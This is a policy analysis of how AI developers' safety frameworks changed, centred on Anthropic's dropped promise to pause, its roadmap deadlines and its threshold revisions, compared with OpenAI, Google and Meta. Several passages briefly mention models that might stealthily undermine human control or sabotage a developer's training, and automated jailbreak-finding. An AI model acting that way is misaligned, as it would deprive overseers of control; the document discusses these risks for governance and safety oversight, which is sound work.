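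Other changes were improvements. AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, a danger that had received one sentence in the old framework. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought it useful that companies shared their reasoning, but she worried that they were giving risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. Such a pattern would fit the theory of time inconsistency well, but the removal of persuasion is at best an uncertain example, because the same decision would have followed if the danger were simply hard to measure.

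### How the frameworks compare

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of version 2. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the capability thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Meta replaced its earlier policy with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it described in the announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The table compares these documents and does not cover xAI. Its information on Meta's framework comes from the announcement.

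| Document | Who can change it | What a rival's conduct permits | What the company publishes | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | Lower safeguards, under the conditions described above | Any such adjustment, and test results for major releases, with redactions | "Must" for safeguards, "could" for adjusting them, "may" for seeking outside opinions |
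| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Several executives may propose changes; the legal department oversees them and two boards or their committees review material ones | No provision | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days | "Will" for updates, "may" for consulting outside experts |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Google, which "may change" its approach and reviews it periodically | Acceptance of more risk if similar models have few safeguards; security that only matches that of similar models | A log of past changes | "Will" for assessments, "recommended" for security levels |
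| Meta, announcement of its framework | Not stated | Not stated | Reports on tests, decisions to release and remaining limitations | "Will" for reports |

The policies differ most in how they treat rivals' conduct. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the developer whose conduct it cites, and has to tell the public. Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, and doesn't have to announce that it has relied on this exception. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, Google would face almost no penalty for using it. Google argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. That is true of security against theft, for example, if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere, but each company then has a reason to wait for the others.

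A framework's verbs are a poor guide to how strict it is. OpenAI's models "must" have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. They can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which the framework expressly bars from delaying a decision indefinitely. The promise to publish reasons within 30 days uses only "will" but is much easier to check. Google's "recommended" security levels are softer still, since Google may accept a lower level that it considers adequate.

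### The forms revision takes

A company can use any of these methods to change what it has to do:

- It can move a date, as Anthropic did when it postponed part of its security study.
- It can raise or redefine a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The word alone doesn't tell a reader whether more or fewer models would now reach them.
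- It can narrow the scope. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers from its tracked categories to its research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds.
- It can replace a requirement with a report. OpenAI used to require a maximum risk score after safeguards, and now requires a Safeguards Report that its advisory group finds convincing.
- It can make a duty conditional on rivals, as OpenAI did with its escape clause. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision.
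- It can retire a goal. Anthropic removed its goal of finding jailbreaks internally from its roadmap on 19 October 2026, thirteen days after completing it.

The same form of revision can reflect success or retreat. Anthropic moves goals to an archive when it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them, so a goal's absence from the roadmap does not show that the company achieved it. The archive includes each goal's original wording and target date, which helps readers tell the difference. OpenAI, by contrast, deprioritized its safety drills because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously, and outsiders have to judge whether that is an adequate substitute.

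Google's framework also allows the company to move an alert threshold when a model reaches it. Alert thresholds are set below a critical level to give warning. When a model reaches one, Google analyses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which may be to update the threshold if Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is reasonable, since a warning that goes off too early is not much use. But Google makes the decision just when keeping the threshold in place would mean more work, which is when its judgement is most likely to be biased.

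### Whether rivals followed Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to hold models back. The changes that Google, Meta and OpenAI announced to their own frameworks between April and September 2026 mostly made those frameworks stricter, though the companies could have cited Anthropic's decision to justify loosening them.

Google's version 3.1, of 17 April, was the clearest tightening. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. Google also recommended stronger security for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, adding measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive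 access and round-the-clock incident response.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, called the update a meaningful improvement. But it criticised the framework's governance section for failing to specify who can block a release or what happens when people inside the company disagree. The stealth threshold is also vague, because it applies when Google cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that version 3.1 was still the latest edition.

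Meta announced its new framework on 8 April and called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". It added a section on loss of control and promised a public report on the safety of its most capable models. These are real additions, but the company's description is not enough to show that Meta kept every older requirement. The new section also placed little burden on Meta at first, because the company tested its model Muse Spark and concluded that it lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

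OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document adds harmful manipulation to the risks OpenAI assesses, thirteen months after the company stopped tracking persuasion. The change is modest because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no risk levels for it and prefers to monitor models after release. The document also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Because OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy the law, it is weak evidence of what the company would have promised voluntarily.

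None of these announcements contains a withdrawal like Anthropic's, though the companies may still agree with Anthropic's reasoning. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had already reserved the right to respond to a careless rival, so it had less need to rewrite its framework for that purpose.

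## How Anthropic's promise to pause was made, qualified and dropped

Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. By October 2024, six months before OpenAI added a similar clause, Anthropic had qualified this promise with a clause that let it respond to careless rivals. It later withdrew the promise anyway. Anthropic has kept the old versions of its policy online, so outsiders can compare the wording at each step.

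### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set two kinds of safeguards for each level of danger. Containment measures, mostly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures, such as tests by experts trying to misuse the model, had to be ready before Anthropic released it. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply.

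Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training and investigate if a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the containment measures were not ready. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

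The main exception was for a "situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards did not qualify. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might move a model to a lower level if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved. But it would not lower a model's level just because other companies' language models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

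Anthropic said it would update the policy but expected most updates to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It called its commitments for the next level "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected the commitment to pause to survive any changes to the details.

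### A wider exception in 2024

In version 2.0, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But if a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not install immediately, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This allowed temporary measures where version 1.0 had required Anthropic to stop training.

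The more important change was in a footnote about competitors, which GovAI quotes. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. The footnote no longer required the other developer to be a clearly bad actor or global catastrophe to be imminent.

In return, Anthropic would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate and, according to thezvi, acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own. The lobbying might have been a small burden, since Anthropic already favoured government action. Admitting that its own product was part of a serious danger would have been harder, and was probably the main deterrent to using the clause.

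Few readers seem to have noticed the footnote. Anthropic's changelog lists what the company calls the most notable changes in version 2.0, including details of how it tests models, but omits the new clause. In the same entry, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made the revision openly, in a public text, but someone who read only its summary would have thought the promise was unchanged.

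### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it would maintain regardless of what its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also dropped the general promise to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready.

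In 2024, Anthropic expected to require enough security to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the weights of models that could dramatically speed up AI research. This is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale defined by RAND, a research organisation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that level to all frontier developers but has not promised to reach it alone.

The revised policy still commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. These include programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls. GovAI stresses that the revision lowered no safeguard then in use. It also points out that the new text leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even these protections.

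The main additions were a public roadmap of goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, which outsiders review in some cases. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If a model is dangerous, the company must say so, even if rivals have similar models and it therefore adds little to the total danger. If such a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

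Anthropic also kept a promise to delay in certain situations. Suppose it has a model able to transform AI research but lacks the safeguards that it thinks such a model needs. What it has promised to do depends on its rivals:

| Version | A careless rival has such a model or is about to | Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | No rival will have such a model soon |
|---|---|---|---|
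| 1.0 (2023) | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause | Pause |
| 2.0 (2024) | Hold back, or lower its safeguards under the clause on competitors | Hold back until the risk is acceptable | Hold back until the risk is acceptable |
| 3.0 (2026) | No promise to delay, but it must report the risk and its reasons | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as its rivals' | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |

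The table leaves out the most likely difficulty, which is that Anthropic won't know how careful its rivals are. Under version 2.0, this uncertainty left the safeguards in place, because Anthropic had to find a reason to lower them. Under version 3.0, the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell, in which case the promise doesn't apply.

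On 2 April 2026, Anthropic published version 3.1 to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which it said was already true under version 3.0. The clarification added no obligation, since no safety policy prevents a company from being more careful than it promised. Anthropic goes a little further in the current version, 3.4, where it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover, but an outsider could hardly ever show that it had failed to consider a pause.

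### A higher bar for AI research

Anthropic also changed the threshold for models that can do AI research. In March 2025 it had split an earlier threshold into two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it dramatically accelerated the growth of AI capabilities.

If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing ways a model with misaligned goals could cause harm and explained how the company had dealt with them. The burden of proof was on Anthropic, so it was not enough that nobody had seen the model misbehave.

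On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk the same day. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every future model that was clearly more capable.

Version 2.0 had also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. Ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder each time, so Anthropic might have had to make the affirmative case for a slightly better model.

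Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. The remaining threshold covered models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to GovAI, this was how Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case, but it recommended that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at that threshold.

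An example in version 3.4 shows how demanding the remaining threshold is. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined effect equals a ninefold increase in computing power. Progress has doubled only if a single year brings as much as two normal years, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), far more than the 18-fold increase that doubling nine would give.

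Since version 3.4, a model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The old lower threshold required it to replace only one junior researcher. Anthropic also clarified that a model does not qualify if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. This exclusion fits the company's aim of marking the point when AI systems start improving themselves at an ever faster rate, but it means Anthropic could depend on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold.

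A separate category in version 3.0 covers part of this gap. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work, for example by manipulating how it trains the next model. Anthropic promises to report on what such systems can do and how it monitors them. It also says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that they will not cause irreversible harm, but it gives no guarantee. Much of an affirmative case may therefore still appear in the Risk Reports, but Anthropic has not promised to stop if the argument is weak.

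### Why Anthropic changed course

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

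Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Ambiguous results weakened its case, and politicians had meanwhile become more interested in economic growth and in competing with other countries. Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for more dangerous models without help. For example, it quoted RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

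RAND's judgement that Level 5 is impossible gives only weak support for the change, because Anthropic's recommendations call for Level 4, which that judgement doesn't rule out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, did address the lower standard. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar. He also said the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds that required such protection in that time.

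In the policy itself, Anthropic put more emphasis on competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made the original promise and had argued for the change for about a year. He thinks a safety policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. The early policy succeeded in this way with jailbreaks, because staff across the company knew they had to make the models robust and worked together to do it. But protection against states seemed so remote that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. He also worried that the focus on stolen weights had drawn attention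 away from more ordinary security weaknesses.

The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The company assessed its own models, and a positive finding at the higher thresholds could have forced it to pause, while a negative finding had no immediate downside for it. When the evidence was ambiguous, the company could defend either conclusion, so there was a strong temptation to choose the one that avoided a pause. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had reached unreasonable conclusions, though he was not a neutral judge of this.

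Anthropic resisted this temptation at least once, in May 2025, when it turned on its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons without being sure that its model needed them. But it could build those protections at a reasonable cost, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done if a positive finding had meant a pause of several years.

Without the promise to pause, Anthropic has less to lose by reporting a danger honestly, but an honest report also does less to reduce the danger. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and asked an outsider to decide whether its models had reached a threshold, which would have weakened the temptation to understate a danger.

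### Objections and replies

Many critics complained that Anthropic had encouraged people to see the promise as firm, and thezvi gives several examples. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause, saying the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, an outside critic, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said that the company was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers, a protection that Anthropic later reduced to a recommendation.

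Hubinger replied that he had said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they proved to be, and said that this deserved criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though he points out that the company could always revise the policy. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic had no right to change it, but employees who cite a promise to silence critics are inviting those critics to rely on it.

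Another objection is that Anthropic dropped the promise just before it could have any effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said that as far as he could recall, AI companies break every promise to later do something safe and expensive "as soon as the bill comes due". Version 3.0 came two weeks after the difficult decision on Opus 4.6, which seems to support him. However, reaching AI R&D-4 would have required a written argument rather than an automatic pause, and Anthropic had already published a similar report. Thomas said that many employees had known about early discussions of such a policy by January 2025, so the idea was much older than Opus 4.6.

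Karnofsky thought waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could discard a safety policy as soon as it became inconvenient. Even thezvi preferred an early admission.

GovAI compares three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep its promise and pause when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. The third, which GovAI prefers, was to drop the promise openly and add other measures. GovAI's own suggestions show that Anthropic had more options than these. For example, it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have forced it to stop while its rivals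 continued.

The pause commitment had also served as a way to draw attention to danger. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, told TIME in remarks quoted by thezvi that he liked the emphasis on public risk reports and roadmaps. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. GovAI agrees that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause.

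Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead". This responds to the demand that Anthropic stop, but not to Painter's worry about losing the alarm, which Karnofsky does address. He expects a long period in which nobody can convincingly show that AI is either safe or dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during this period would look alarmist and might only encourage its competitors. He may be right, but no company has tried such a pause, and his argument applies less well to a pause after an obvious accident.

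The revision may also have damaged trust in whatever Anthropic promises next. thezvi concludes that the company now has only statements of intent. When Thomas described a feature of the new policy as something Anthropic was "committed" to, Habryka objected, and Thomas offered to say "committed to under this policy" instead. Elsewhere, Thomas said that Anthropic keeps to its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly when it does not. On his view, a commitment is a rule that the company follows until it announces a different one. Such a commitment has some value because outsiders can check whether Anthropic follows the rule and see when it changes, but it offers little reassurance about expensive obligations that lie years ahead.

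Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the revision, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they decided the Risk Reports and the roadmap were valuable. They remain concerned that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work, and that other companies may drop their commitments without adding anything to replace them.

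They also argue that if only collective action can make AI safe, as Anthropic says, the company should campaign harder for regulation. The old escape clause would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in such a campaign if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its rivals' conduct when the industry's overall risk is high, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, but it does not promise any particular amount of effort.

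### Which causes the documents support

Anthropic seems to have learned that its thresholds were hard to apply. It redefined the one for AI research in February, April and July 2026. By April it had already given up its general promise to pause, so it had less to gain from a convenient definition. But the difficulty of applying thresholds does not by itself justify dropping the pause. Version 2.0 already required Anthropic to assume the worst when results were unclear. The ambiguity made that rule more burdensome, and Anthropic then decided that it should not bear the burden alone.

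Anthropic warned as early as 2023 that meeting the higher safety levels might require technical breakthroughs, and it promised to prepare financially for a pause. It could not have known then whether governments would be ready to help when the time came. Of the reasons Anthropic gave, the change in the political climate therefore best explains why the promise seemed sensible in 2023 but unreasonable in 2026. Karnofsky gives this change less weight. He says that his view that strong regulation was unlikely was not new, and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

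Competition is less convincing as a separate cause. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not arisen, and its old escape clause already applied if a rival was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards. The rewrite gave Anthropic more freedom mainly when it did not know how careful its rivals were, or when they were some distance behind but likely to catch up soon.

The pattern also fits time inconsistency. Anthropic kept the protections it had already put in place and withdrew the promise whose main burdens were still to come, after enjoying some of its benefits. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the company had used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point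 about regulation, saying that the policy's supporters had hoped governments would turn such commitments into law.

One test is whether Anthropic would have written version 3.0 in 2023 if it had known what it knows now. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a much less ambitious policy from the start, which is evidence that he sincerely changed his mind about the design. But a weaker policy would probably have attracted fewer recruits and less goodwill, and his answer doesn't show whether the company would have given up those benefits.

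The texts do not show Anthropic's motive either. A company that wanted to protect its revenue could have published the same policy as one that believed the world was safer with it at the frontier, and many people at Anthropic may have cared about both. The long preparation makes a panicked reaction to one model unlikely, but people who see an expensive obligation coming may also start early on removing it.

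Anthropic's actions when caution is expensive are better evidence. In April 2026 thezvi predicted that the company would use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and he promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. If the pause proves long and costly, it will be good evidence against his prediction, though it won't show whether Anthropic would have paused sooner under the old promise.

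## What happens when the date arrives

Time inconsistency explains why a company may want to revise a promise, but it doesn't predict when. In bargaining experiments, people often put off a hard decision until a deadline forces it. Anthropic's records of its own goals and policies show what one AI company did as its deadlines approached.

### Bargaining up to the last second

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports four experiments on when negotiators reach agreement. Pairs of people negotiated anonymously by computer over how to divide lottery tickets, which determined each person's chance of winning a prize. If they did not agree before time ran out, neither could win. A large share of the pairs who agreed did so in the final seconds. Varying the experimental conditions changed the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Later experiments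 with other rules also produced many last-moment deals.

A company that has promised an expensive safeguard has good reasons to wait, much as a bargainer does. A bargainer who holds off conceding loses nothing before the deadline, and the other person may give in first. A company that waits can use its staff for other work, and it may learn that the safeguard is unnecessary. We should therefore expect many companies to decide late whether to finish the work, postpone it or drop it.

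The experiments are a much weaker guide to which of these a company will choose. The bargainers could not move their deadline, and both lost the prize if they missed it. A company can usually move the date of a voluntary promise on its own, and it may already have gained much of the benefit of making the promise. The comparison works better when a company needs someone else's agreement to keep its promise. For example, the companies in the White House accord have to settle fees and access with their auditors by 31 December 2026, and they may well do so at the last moment.

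### Twelve dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best public record of how an AI company treats its own deadlines. The table shows every goal as it stood in late November 2026, based on the roadmap's change log and the archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Date set | Original target | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
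| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 19 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Keep Claude in line with its published constitution | 19 February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bounty programme does | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
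| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | Finished on 30 September, with gaps |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 2 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Renamed in October | Finished on 30 September |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | Not stated | 1 July 2027 | Widened on 19 October | Open |
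| Automate investigations of attacks | Not stated | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | Not stated | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 19 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development | 19 October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

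Anthropic had closed seven of the twelve goals. By its own account, it met three by their original dates: the data report, the prototype and the method of finding jailbreaks. It recorded two more as complete one day and seven days after they were due but did not say when it had finished them, so they may have been slightly late. It moved the date of the sixth and met the new date, and it narrowed the seventh and later retired it.

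These results somewhat resemble those of the bargaining experiments. Anthropic finished, or recorded as finished, five of the seven goals within a week of the target date then in force. The records may exaggerate this clustering, because a company can easily enter the due date as the completion date for work it finished a little earlier or later.

Anthropic postponed the first phase of its project on extreme security practices. In May, when it transferred staff to more urgent security work, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October, it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, so it seems to have delayed the project rather than abandoned it. The project was also supposed to simulate physical security, but Anthropic concentrated on other work instead, which left a gap.

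For part of the summer, the roadmap gave 15 September as the deadline for this phase. On 29 July, Anthropic corrected the date to 30 September and called 15 September a typing error. The log entry for 5 May had already given 30 September. Without the log, the correction would have looked like another postponement.

Anthropic aims not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it, and the postponement complied with that aim because the reason was a change of priorities. But a company with limited staff can nearly always describe a failure to meet a goal as a change of priorities. The goal that received the extra staff is not due until July 2027, and the company has promised only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list. Employees can see the unredacted roadmap and may be able to tell whether the transfer of staff was worthwhile, but outsiders will find it difficult.

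### A goal retired after its date

The goal that Anthropic retired concerned Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic had promised to publish changes to the document within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the deadline to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new version, whether internally or externally. This loosened the commitment, though Anthropic called it a clarification. The company can now keep a revision private for as long as it has not deployed a model trained on it.

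The rest of the goal was due on 1 October. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had kept the public constitution up to date and evidence from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) had become an important part of its alignment assessments, but it had not tested its arguments for the models' safety as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. A later check of another sample found nothing either.

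Dropping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, although Anthropic ran both the check and the reviews that made it look redundant. The shortfall in testing is harder to excuse. In February, Anthropic had "high confidence" that it could achieve the parts of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability, but said it would need more of these tests to be thorough. It reported the shortfall candidly, but eighteen days late. "Partly missed" would be a fairer description than "retired", which doesn't show whether Anthropic met the goal.

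After 19 October, the roadmap had no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic said it would spend more time considering which goals were most useful, and it retained the promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of a deployment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists systematic alignment assessments among the measures Anthropic plans for models that can automate AI research. GovAI describes the company as committed to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals at that threshold. Part of the work is therefore still due, but when models reach a capability threshold rather than on a set date.

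### How much the tally is worth

Anthropic set these goals, decided whether it had met them and wrote the log. The most detailed evidence in the log is for Anthropic's method of finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared an automated system with human participants in bounties that it ran between 20 April and 11 September. It tested eight questions against three generations of the programs that block dangerous requests, for a total of 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

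This is a strong result, and Anthropic could not easily have produced it by stretching a definition. But the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison Anthropic describes covers only biological ones. Anthropic also judged for itself that the system's findings were more substantial overall than all the participants' combined. It said it would publish a longer account of the experiment.

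The goals also differ greatly in difficulty. Anthropic was "highly confident" about both of the goals due on 1 April, only 41 days after it set them. One required a report, and the other required choosing and starting some projects. Downs and colleagues would give little weight to meeting these goals, since Anthropic might have done most of the work anyway. The jailbreak goal was more ambitious. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in it and described it as a research problem.

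Some goals are almost impossible to miss. Once the report on customers' data was complete, Anthropic had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it would not set one. It announced that it would not, saying that its internal processes would provide enough pressure. The goal for a framework on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, can similarly be met by publishing a proposal or explaining why there isn't one. Such goals oblige a company to say something by the date, which is useful, but put little pressure on it to do the underlying work.

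### Requirements that changed as they applied

The dates in the roadmap are soft goals. Anthropic has also changed several firmer requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy close to when they took effect.

The simplest case is the round of evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. Its old policy required a new round after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after three months of other improvements, such as fine-tuning. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold threshold but extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it was also clarifying how to measure the interval, but the revision still loosened the requirement, since a model whose effective compute grows slowly can now improve for twice as long between full tests.

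Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, and a three-day delay is too short to suggest that the company was hiding anything. But the delay doesn't show that the teams needed three more months. By May 2025, Anthropic required the testing to finish "ideally" within about a month of the trigger, so even the new interval was not a strict deadline.

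#### The insiders of version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its third level of safeguards for the first time. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised security controls against "most insider risk". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk", which excluded employees who had permanent access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called these employees "sophisticated".

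The word "sophisticated" suggests unusual skill, but an ordinary engineer meets this definition just by having access. An employee who could request access but hasn't done so seems to fit both definitions. The size of the loosening depends on how many employees have access, which outsiders do not know. The change may also have weakened protection against outside attackers. Anthropic still promised to resist organised criminals, but criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

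Anthropic's reason is that a few dishonest employees add little to the danger from amateurs with a jailbreak. This makes sense if thieves would keep a stolen model to themselves, but it is less convincing if they would sell or publish it.

Under version 2.1, the stronger standard applied once Anthropic could no longer show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Public documents don't show when that happened for Opus 4, or whether the company's security met the old standard then. Anthropic may have met it, relied on temporary measures that the policy allowed, or been in undisclosed breach until the text changed.

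There is an innocent explanation for the timing. Anthropic had expected that it might need these protections for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it had probably been preparing them for some time, and people often discover the problems with a rule when they first apply it. Even so, outsiders had only eight days to object before the release.

The same release would also have been the deadline for Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, but the company had withdrawn that promise 52 days earlier, on 31 March 2025.

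#### The weapons threshold of version 3.3

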